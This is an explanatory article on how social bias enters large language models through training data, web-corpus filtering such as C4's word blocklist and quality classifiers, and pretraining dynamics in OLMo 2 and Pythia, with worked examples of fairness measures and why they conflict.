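# Bias in the training data of large language models, and whether narrower datasets reduce it or move it

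## What bias in training data means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to make these predictions from training data rather than from rules written by its developers. This data is a vast collection of text that people mostly wrote for other purposes, and the model learns the prejudices in it along with the grammar and facts. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines social bias as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that arise from historical and structural imbalances of power.

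Many developers now train or adapt models on narrower collections, such as medical papers or hiring records, partly in the hope of fairer results. Whether this works depends on what counts as bias and at which point it is measured, but researchers often leave the term undefined. *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published in four leading venues over ten years, and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias. Of the 189 papers, 151 studied gender and only 57 studied race or ethnicity, so there is much more evidence about some groups than others.

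### How a model is made, and where narrower data enters

Large language models are trained in stages, which few developers disclose in full. The Allen Institute for AI did so with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), releasing the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 76.1% of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code about 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

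A shorter stage, midtraining, follows and uses about 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many as the stage before it. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists expanding a model into new domains as one purpose of midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues hold small, valuable sources back until this stage because those sources might make no difference among trillions of tokens. They also keep question-and-answer material for the later stages, partly because it has an outsized effect on test scores.

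The pretrained model is good at continuing text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate example answers, then train it on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. They often add a round in which the model is rewarded for good output. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe for the first two steps, used 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs.

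Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Developers fine-tune during post-training, and a hospital or an employer can fine-tune the finished model again on its own records. The dataset may be domain-specific, meaning it contains text from one field, such as medicine or law. It may also be task-specific, with examples of a single task and usually the desired answer for each, such as comments that someone has marked toxic or not toxic.

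A developer can pretrain a model only on a domain-specific dataset, add the dataset at midtraining, or fine-tune on it at the end. Task-specific data usually comes late. The choice matters for bias because only pretraining from scratch on narrow data keeps out the open web. Otherwise, the developer adds the narrow dataset to a general-purpose model, meaning one trained on broad data and not adapted to any one field. For example, a general-purpose model that a clinic fine-tunes on patient notes has still learned from billions of web pages.

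### Four ways in which data can be biased

The simplest defect in training data is that it leaves some people out. The Olmo 3 pipeline for web pages runs a language classifier over each document and keeps only those that contain English text. This is sensible for an English-language model, but it means that a community that writes mainly in Tamil or Quechua appears in the data chiefly as others describe it in English.

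Groups that do appear in the training data may be portrayed negatively. Gallegos and colleagues give the association of "Muslim" with "terrorist" as an example of a stereotype that models reproduce. Adding more text about a group does not by itself fix this, and will make the bias worse if the new text repeats the stereotype.

Label bias is a different problem. It occurs when the answers a dataset marks as right are wrong more often for one group than for another. It can affect preference pairs, which developers commonly use to train a reward model, a second model that scores the first model's answers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American Language in reward models, points out that the preferences often come from unrepresentative annotators. If those annotators mark down a dialect, the reward model learns to treat the dialect itself as a sign of low quality.

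Finally, a dataset may contain proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected trait without naming it. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of the Apple Card, a credit card for which several married couples noticed that the wife had received a much lower limit than the husband. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. But leaving a trait out of the data does not remove it when other features reveal it, as a postcode reveals race and income. Removing a trait from running text is even harder. In the paper's example, a sentence says that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal, and it no longer makes sense without the country. Language models can also guess an author's age, location and gender from ordinary Reddit posts,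 so deleting explicit mentions would not be enough.

Narrowing the data can reduce one of these defects and make another worse. A file of past hiring decisions contains few of the slurs found on the open web, but it records the judgments of past managers. A model trained on the file will learn to reproduce those judgments, including any that were biased.

### Kinds of harm, and the place of measurement

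Researchers divide the resulting harms into representational and allocational. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, for instance through a stereotype or an insult. Allocational harm occurs when a group receives fewer jobs, loans, medical treatments or other goods. Gallegos and colleagues note that representational harm can lead to allocational harm. For example, a system that associates a group with crime may rank its members lower as prospective tenants. They also count poorer performance on a group's dialect as representational, although the same failure in a system used by a benefits office could cost someone money.

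Researchers can also measure bias before or after a model is adapted to a task. Upstream bias is bias in the pretrained model before adaptation. A tester might compare the words a model is likely to produce after "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for", or use a benchmark of paired sentences, one stereotyped and one not. Downstream bias is bias in what the adapted model does on its task, such as which résumés it ranks highest. Upstream tests take few resources, and a developer can run them before choosing an application. But they do not measure the decisions that affect people, such as who gets a job, and a low upstream score is poor evidence about those decisions. Anthis and colleagues argue that even strong results on the popular bias benchmarks do not amount to fairness.

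### The measures

Most downstream measures compare a statistic across groups. Gallegos and colleagues write the general requirement as |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε, where M is the chosen statistic, G and G′ are two groups, and ε is the largest acceptable difference. The choice of M determines which differences between the groups the measure can detect.

For decisions such as hiring, the plainest choice is the selection rate:

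selection rate of G = members of G selected ÷ members of G who applied

The impact ratio puts a group's rate in relation to the highest one:

impact ratio of G = selection rate of G ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

US practice treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and New York City's audit law for hiring software relies on this ratio. It can be calculated without knowing who deserved the job, which is both its strength and the usual complaint against it.

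The true positive rate brings merit in. It is the share of truly qualified people whom the system picks out:

true positive rate of G = qualified members of G selected ÷ qualified members of G who applied

true positive rate gap = true positive rate of G − true positive rate of G′

The counterfactual test works on single cases. The tester takes an input x, changes only a demographic cue such as the name, and checks whether the output f stays the same:

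f(x with cue a) = f(x with cue b)

The test measures how often the decision flips, or how far the average score moves, over many such pairs. It is easy to run on a language model and needs no labels, but it covers only the cue that changed. Anthis and colleagues object that a realistic counterfactual would differ in more than the features visible in the text, because someone who had grown up as a member of another group might have a different school, career and way of writing. A system that ignores names can therefore still penalise someone for attending a women's college.

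### Why the measures conflict

Suppose that an employer uses a system to choose among 200 applicants. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 25 |
| Selected | 50 | 25 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Precision (share of those selected who are qualified) | 40/50 = 0.80 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
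| False positive rate (share of the unqualified who are selected) | 10/50 = 0.20 | 5/75 ≈ 0.07 |

The impact ratio of Group B is 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.5, far below the warning line, but the true positive rate gap is zero. An auditor could correctly report either a serious disparity or none, depending on which measure they used.

The groups' selection rates differ because their base rates differ. The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified, which is 50% in Group A and 25% in Group B. A selection rate equals the base rate times the true positive rate, divided by the precision. Here the true positive rate and the precision are the same in both groups, so they cancel, and the impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates.

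The employer can raise the ratio to 0.8 by selecting 40 people from Group B. If the true positive rate there stays at 0.8, all 15 additional recruits are unqualified. Precision in Group B then drops to 0.5, so it no longer equals Group A's, and the false positive rate rises to 20/75, or about 0.27. Even if the system found every qualified member of Group B, 15 of the 40 recruits would be unqualified, and the true positive rate would be 1.0 for Group B against 0.8 for Group A. The employer could instead select only 31 people from Group A, but then at most 62% of that group's qualified applicants would get a job, compared with 80% in Group B.

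The false positive rates in the table differ for the same reason. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the relation. With p for the base rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for Group A and 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8 ≈ 0.07 for Group B. If the system makes any errors, two groups with different base rates cannot have the same precision, true positive rate and false positive rate all at once.

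Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica showed that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both statements were correct. In the Florida data behind the dispute, the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With base rates that far apart, a tool that is equally precise for both groups must have different error rates for them.

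Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. Within each group, 70% of the people who receive a score of 70%, for example, should be truly positive. The average score of truly positive people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of truly negative people. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software. Choosing which condition to give up is a moral and legal decision that the theorem does not settle.

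These results assume that the labels are correct, but they may not be. If past assessors underrated Group B, and 15 of its rejected applicants were qualified, the true positive rate for Group B would be 20/40, or 0.5, but the audit would still show 0.8. The impact ratio would not change, because it doesn't use labels. When there is reason to distrust the labels, a low impact ratio deserves more weight than a reassuring true positive rate.

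All of these group measures also require a defined population, a defined decision and an agreed list of protected traits. A résumé ranker has all three, but a general-purpose model that drafts emails, answers medical questions and scores loan applications does not. Anthis and colleagues conclude that no such model can be fair across all its uses. This supports testing models one use at a time more than it supports narrowing their training data, because a narrow use makes unfairness easier to measure but does not reduce it.

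### Reduced or shifted

A narrower dataset reduces bias when the chosen measure improves for the disadvantaged group in the use that matters, and results for the other groups, measures and stages checked get no worse. It shifts bias when that improvement comes with a deterioration for another group, on another measure, or at another stage between pretraining and use. The conclusion is only as reliable as the set of checks behind it, and a developer who looks at a single number cannot detect a shift.

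A model's average score on a bias test can rise even as its answers about some groups get worse. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small open models on preference pairs about gender alone, then tested them on nine traits. They took their questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark in which half the questions lack the information needed for an answer. One such question mentions a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which is the good one, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Overall accuracy rose for every trait in all three models. On the ambiguous questions, however, accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three, and in one model so did accuracy for sexual orientation and disability. Any unfounded guess counts as an error, whichever person it disfavours, so the drop shows that the models guessed more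 often about appearance, not necessarily that they became more prejudiced. The training and test questions also share a format, and some of one model's overall gain may come from following that format better.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, looked for the same effect on a larger scale. They ran 160 experiments on ten models, each targeting bias about race, religion, gender or profession. The score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for untargeted categories declined significantly in 31.5% of the checks. The score combines stereotyping with coherence, so part of that decline may come from less coherent output rather than more stereotyping. The experiments changed prompts and the models' internals, not the training data, so the results are a reason to check for shifts in bias after narrowing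 a dataset, but they don't prove that such shifts will occur.

An employer who raises Group B's impact ratio to 0.8 and in doing so increases the group's false positive rate has shifted bias from one measure to another, so no experiment is needed to show that such shifts can happen.

Bias that shifts between stages is harder to see. Early work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, found that embeddings trained on Google News placed "computer programmer" towards the male end of a gender scale and "homemaker" towards the female end. Researchers removed that scale from the embeddings, and results on the upstream test improved. Later work, which Anthis and colleagues cite, found that words with similar gender associations still lay close together. A hiring tool built on the corrected embeddings could recover the association from a word's neighbours, and the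 bias would then reappear downstream despite the better upstream result.

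## The C4 web corpus: how filtering decides whose text is learned

Bias can enter before training begins, when developers choose which web pages a model will learn from. The best-documented case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of English web text that Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google built to train their T5 language model. They published the recipe in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They started from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, which yields around 20 terabytes of text a month. Most of that was menus, error messages, duplicates and other debris, and they reduced it to about 750 gigabytes with a few fixed rules:

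- Keep only lines that have at least three words and end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
- Drop pages with fewer than five sentences.
- Drop pages that contain any word on a public list of "bad words".
- Drop pages with a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", and drop lines that mention Javascript.
- Keep one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurs more than once.
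- Drop pages that a language detector rates as less than 99% likely to be English.

Raffel and colleagues chose C4's filtering rules with T5's tasks in mind, such as translation and summarisation. They listed offensive language, placeholder text and source code as material unlikely to help with those tasks.

Two years later, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and released copies of it at three stages of filtering. Of 1.1 billion pages in English, 395 million passed every rule other than the word list, and 365 million of those also passed the word list. They examined the 30 million pages that only the word list removed. They did not break down the other 700 million or so discarded pages by group, so the best-known findings about C4 concern a small part of what the rules removed.

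### Collection, language and layout

Writers are missing from C4 before any filtering if the crawler never collects their pages. Dodge and colleagues used the location of a page's server as a rough guide to where its writer lived. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers.

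But many people publish on servers outside their own country. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to try to assign a region to each of 30.9 billion documents in two newer web corpora, and succeeded for 25.6% of them. In a sample of the labels they trusted most, only 21.9% matched the country of the server. The true share of Nigerian writing in C4 is therefore uncertain, and may well be higher than the audit's figure.

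Language detection filters out some people who write in English. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" page and one other page from each of 10.3 million websites. They inferred the creators' interests, occupations and locations from the "about" pages, then ran ten filters on the other pages. Although every page had already passed one English test, when they cut the pages that scored lowest on a detector called CLD2, sites from Eastern Asia lost pages 2.4 times as often as sites from Northern Europe. The low scores came partly from names of products, people and places, and from pages that carried the same text in two languages. Asian pages still scored lowest on every detector after the researchers allowed for topic and length.

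Rules about layout also remove some kinds of writing more than others. C4's punctuation rule deletes every line of a poem written without full stops. Lucy and colleagues tested a comparable set of rules, which DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, and found that they removed 47% of pages from fashion sites but 19% of pages from law sites. Many of the fashion pages were product listings built around pictures. The rules also removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, although the researchers had expected organisations to lose fewer pages because they can pay for editors.

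### The word blocklist

C4's filter removed any page that contained a word from Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. Shutterstock, a picture library, used the list to filter search suggestions and recommendations. It calls the choice of words subjective and gives its test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" A false match in a search box removes one suggestion, but in C4 it removed the whole page.

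The list was therefore more likely to remove long pages. A medical article or a court judgment has many more chances than a short advert to contain the word "sex". By the audit's counts, removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430, so the list cut 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

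Researchers used a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to assign each page to the dialect it most resembled. C4's word blocklist removed 42% of the pages assigned to African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One likely reason is that the list includes a reclaimed slur, which listeners find less offensive when a Black speaker uses it.

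The dialect labels behind these rates are unreliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language (another name for the same variety) to check C4 texts that the same model had labelled. In the best-scoring group, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 44.7% of texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so the 42% partly measures how often the filter removed web clutter.

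Deas and colleagues also found that, by the same labels, African American Language made up 0.11% of pages (about one in 900) before the blocklist was applied and 0.07% after. The blocklist deleted more than a third of those pages, but most of the shortage arises earlier, from what people publish, what the crawler collects and what the other rules delete.

The 2021 audit also compared 22 kinds of identity mention, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. It measured how strongly each went together with removal, using pointwise mutual information:

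PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) ÷ (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

The value is zero when a mention makes no difference and rises as removal becomes more likely. Words for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored highest, but the audit gives no removal percentages. The researchers also read a sample of 50 removed pages. Inoffensive or non-sexual pages made up 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay", and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

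### Quality classifiers and duplicates

C4 relied on fixed rules. Many later corpora add a quality classifier, a small program trained to tell good text from bad. OpenAI used one for GPT-3, and Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. As examples of good text they took 240 million words, in equal parts from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. As bad examples they took 240 million words of random Common Crawl text. The classifier then scores a new page with a weighted sum:

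P(high quality) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is how often a word or short phrase occurs on the page, each w is that phrase's weight, and b is a constant. Training raises the weights of phrases that are more common in the good examples than in the crawl. The score therefore measures how closely a page resembles the chosen sources, which have a narrow set of authors. For example, 71% of Reddit users in 2016 were men, and Wikipedia has few editors from rural areas.

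Gururangan and colleagues ran the classifier on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. A doubling of local home values, or a 14-point rise in the urban share of the population, was associated with a rise of only one percentage point in the average score. Together, the school and neighbourhood features explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Topic had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Part of the gap between schools may therefore come from what their students choose to write about.

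The scores did not match other measures of quality either. Articles from factually unreliable news sites scored as well as those from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored lower than fan fiction.

Changing the examples of good text used to train a filter changes whose pages it keeps. Lucy and colleagues compared classifiers trained on several reference sources by simulating two cuts, one that kept only the highest-scoring tenth of pages and one that removed only the lowest-scoring tenth. With Reddit-linked pages as the reference, the first cut kept 43% of pages by game developers, and the second removed 31% of pages by home inspectors. With Wikipedia as the reference, pages by sopranos and prize laureates scored well. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower on all of these classifiers, though the relationship was weak.

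Newer classifiers select "educational" text. A large language model rates sample pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learns to imitate the ratings, which makes it practical to score billions of pages. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Average scores rose on all three classifiers they tested, and between 5% and a little over 7% of pages moved from rejection to acceptance. This suggests that people who write in another register get lower scores for style alone. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered in this way, also has the smallest share of African American Language that Deas and colleagues found in any corpus, at 0.0009% of documents, compared with about 0.03% in FineWeb, the broader corpus it comes from.

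Deas and colleagues also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave lower scores to African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so using a formal reference source does not always disadvantage a dialect.

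Duplicate removal is harder to assess because these audits did not measure its effects by group. C4 kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage. This rule removes repeated boilerplate and abuse, but it also leaves only one copy of a prayer or song that a community has posted on hundreds of sites.

### Removing abuse and losing speech

One argument for filtering is that a model that met the word "lesbian" mainly in pornography would learn that association. Most of the removed pages about lesbians and gay men in the audit's small sample did contain offensive or sexual material. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which filtering made models produce less unsafe text but lowered their test scores somewhat. Text that resembles a group's speech also may not come from that group. The native speakers who checked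 C4 for Deas and colleagues thought that 51% of the texts with African American features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The speakers also found more stereotyped text in the version of C4 without the blocklist, but this finding is weak because they agreed so little about what counts as a stereotype.

Dodge and colleagues counter that a model will perform poorly for people whose language its developers have removed from the training data, for example in search or translation. They add that word lists miss politely phrased abuse, and they advise against using blocklists on web text at all. Their objection applies most strongly to word lists, which filter text regardless of who is speaking or why. Classifiers can use context, but the evidence so far does not show that they avoid the problem.

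In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, 2026), Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on samples of Common Crawl. They identified named people in the text, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

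| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
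| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier (Reddit links) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed women at least as often as men of the same origin. Pornography accounts for some of this, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women removed. These filters add little to the large imbalance already in the corpus. Women made up 21.5% of mentions before filtering, and at these rates the Shutterstock list would lower that to 21.2%. The quality classifiers removed men more often, and the one based on Reddit links would raise women's share to almost 25%.

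Quality filters are also a poor substitute for harm filters. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those the other filters had flagged as toxic. The Reddit-based one kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. A developer who relied on either would increase the proportion of toxic sentences in the data.

Stranisci and colleagues extended the comparison to transgender people. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the Shutterstock list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages cover only flagged sentences, so they do not show how much of all writing about transgender people the filters remove. Two annotators, both linguistics students, would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read. The researchers deliberately chose many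 sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure probably overstates the error rate on ordinary text.

Some researchers want to avoid the choice between keeping and deleting toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding toxic text to pretraining made the initial model more toxic but, up to a point, easier to steer away from toxicity afterwards. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method for rewriting toxic passages before training. Models trained on the rewritten text were much less toxic, but the rewriting sometimes weakened tone, sarcasm and emotional force, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to preserve how a community writes.

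### What developers disclose

Outsiders could audit C4 because its makers published their rules and scripts. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical papers on language models and their training data and found that such openness had become rare. They found no mention of a filter for harmful pretraining text in the reports for Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Mixtral. Google's Gemini report mentioned filtering based on the company's own policies but gave no method that others could repeat. Dolma, the Allen Institute's earlier open corpus, was one of the exceptions. Its makers released their filters and tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

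The models in that survey date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors may use better filters. European Union law now requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, but outsiders otherwise depend on what each company chooses to publish. Deas and colleagues could not examine the corpora behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, so the evidence about whose text the filters remove comes almost entirely from open corpora.

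## OLMo 2 and Pythia: when bias appears during training

Developers who hope to correct a model with narrower data need to know when it learns its associations, because most narrow datasets are used late in training, after the model has already learned from a vast amount of web text. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured stereotyped preferences in more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They found that the preferences appear early in pretraining and change little overall after that, and concluded that effective debiasing has to happen in pretraining.

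Few developers publish their checkpoints, so the study uses models from projects that do. The researchers followed OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, from the first step of pretraining to the finished assistant. They used versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They followed Pythia 1B, an older model with no post-trained version, through pretraining only. They also tested ten smaller Pythia models that differ only in random seed, and 25 models that differ only in training data.

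### How a sentence-pair test works

The main results come from two tests of upstream bias, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The first, introduced in *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), is a set of sentence pairs that crowdworkers wrote about stereotypes of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States. Yahia and colleagues used 2,106 items from StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 pairs.

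The two sentences in a pair are almost identical. In some pairs the group changes, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. In others the description changes, such as from "lazy" to "diligent" in a sentence about people in Italy. StereoSet adds a meaningless third sentence, such as "The chess player was fox", to check that the model rates meaningful sentences as more likely than meaningless ones.

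The tester does not ask the model anything. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence. Longer sentences tend to be less probable, so the researchers take the logarithm and divide it by the sentence's length in bytes (in English, roughly its number of characters):

sentence score = log P(sentence) ÷ bytes in the sentence

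bias score = pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher ÷ all pairs

A bias score of 50% means the model prefers the stereotype as often as its opposite. The score records which sentence the model prefers, but not how strongly.

Correcting for length can reverse the result. Suppose a model gives a natural log probability of −36.0 to the sentence about lazy Italians, which has 45 bytes, and −38.2 to the sentence about diligent Italians, which has 49 bytes. The first sentence is about nine times as probable, but its score per byte is lower (−0.80 versus −0.78), so the pair counts as a preference against the stereotype.

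### When the scores rise

The scores of OLMo 2 1B on CrowS-Pairs rose steeply and then levelled off:

| Point in training | Share of pretraining completed | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 100% | 59.7% |
| End of midtraining | – | 59.7% |
| Finished assistant | – | 59.7% |

Yahia and colleagues found that bias rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining. Nearly 90% of the total increase had occurred by then. Those steps covered about 270 billion tokens, almost as many as are used to train a Pythia model from start to finish. The other models followed a similar pattern.

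Bias rose together with language ability. Across 40 pretraining checkpoints, scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet had correlations of 0.90 and 0.84 with performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The researchers suggest that a model learns stereotypes the way it learns grammar, by picking up frequent patterns of words. The correlations are weak support for this, because any two quantities that climb quickly and then flatten will correlate, even if they are unrelated.

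Scores for individual categories also changed while the overall score stayed level. From the end of midtraining to the finished assistant, the score for race fell from 60.0% to 56.3%, closer to neutral, while the score for nationality rose from 53.2% to 57.9%. Some of these changes rest on few examples, such as the rise for nationality, which amounts to ten pairs out of 216.

A bigger problem is that 50% is not a reliable neutral point. Before any training, OLMo 2 1B scored 20.7% on religion and 56.9% on gender. An untrained model treats all tokens as about equally likely, so its scores probably depend on how the sentences split into tokens. By the end of pretraining, the religion score was 43.2%. Measured against 50%, the model leaned slightly against religious stereotypes, but it had moved more than 20 points towards them during pretraining.

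### Co-occurrence in the training text

To find more direct evidence that the bias comes from the corpus, the researchers counted how often words appear near each other in the training text. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which the C4 audit applied to identity mentions and deleted pages. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance.

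Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 text windows. "Nurse" occurs in 1,000 of them, and "she" and "he" occur in 100,000 each. If the words were unrelated, a tenth of the "nurse" windows would contain "she" and a tenth would contain "he", or 100 windows in each case. In fact "nurse" occurs with "she" in 300 windows and with "he" in 50:

PMI(nurse, she) = log₂ (300 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.58

PMI(nurse, he) = log₂ (50 ÷ 100) = −1

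The two scores differ by 2.58. Each point represents a doubling, so this corpus links "nurse" with "she" about six times as strongly as with "he".

Yahia and colleagues calculated this kind of difference for the pairs in both tests, using samples of OLMo 2 and Pythia's training text. They counted two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. They then checked whether the model favoured the stereotype most on the pairs with the largest differences. Because word frequency and sentence length could create such a relationship on their own, they ranked the pairs on every measure, used frequency and length to predict the rankings for PMI and model bias, and correlated the parts of those two rankings that frequency and length did not account for.

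The untrained OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B models showed no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for both models on both tests. It rose sharply at first, then stayed fairly stable, and post-training largely preserved it. In the finished base models it was also positive for most individual types of bias, so no single category accounts for the result.

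At step 2,000, OLMo 2 1B still had an overall CrowS-Pairs score of 47.7%, which would normally be interpreted as unbiased, but the correlation shows that the model was already learning the corpus's associations. It had trained on only about 4 billion tokens by then, so even a fairly small specialist corpus may be large enough to teach a new model the associations in that corpus.

This evidence is stronger than the link with language ability, but it is still a correlation, because the researchers did not change the word counts and retrain the model to see whether its preferences changed to match. PMI also doesn't measure what a text means, so an article that criticises the stereotype of the female nurse adds to the same count as one that repeats it.

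### Different seeds

A random seed determines a model's starting values and the order of its training text. The ten Pythia models with different seeds each have 410 million parameters and were trained on the same data. Their CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% overall (3.94 points) and from 45.8% to 65.3% for physical appearance (19.44 points).

The second range may come more from the small size of the test than from lasting differences between the models. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about physical appearance. If a coin toss decided each pair, ten runs would typically give a range of about 18 points. Either way, a developer learns very little from a single model's score for physical appearance.

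Choosing the seed with the least biased score would not help either, because the model closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet. The results also differed for the models as a group. The average score for religion was 38.0% on CrowS-Pairs and 64.2% on StereoSet, so on average the same models leaned against religious stereotypes on the first test and towards them on the second.

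### Different training data

The comparison of training data uses DataDecide, a public set of models built for this purpose. Each of the 25 models has about a billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, but their data recipes differ. The table shows some of the scores. The margin of error is about 2.4 points on CrowS-Pairs and about 2.1 on StereoSet.

| Training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
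|---|---|---|
| C4 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 57.2% | 61.4% |
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Falcon+CC (web text) | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by quality classifier | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline (web text) | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by quality classifier | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by educational classifier | 52.0% | 60.0% |

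Switching from one broad corpus to another made little difference to the overall scores. Removing part of a corpus had uneven effects. Removing Reddit from Dolma moved the model's gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, but it reduced measured racial bias on one test and increased it on the other.

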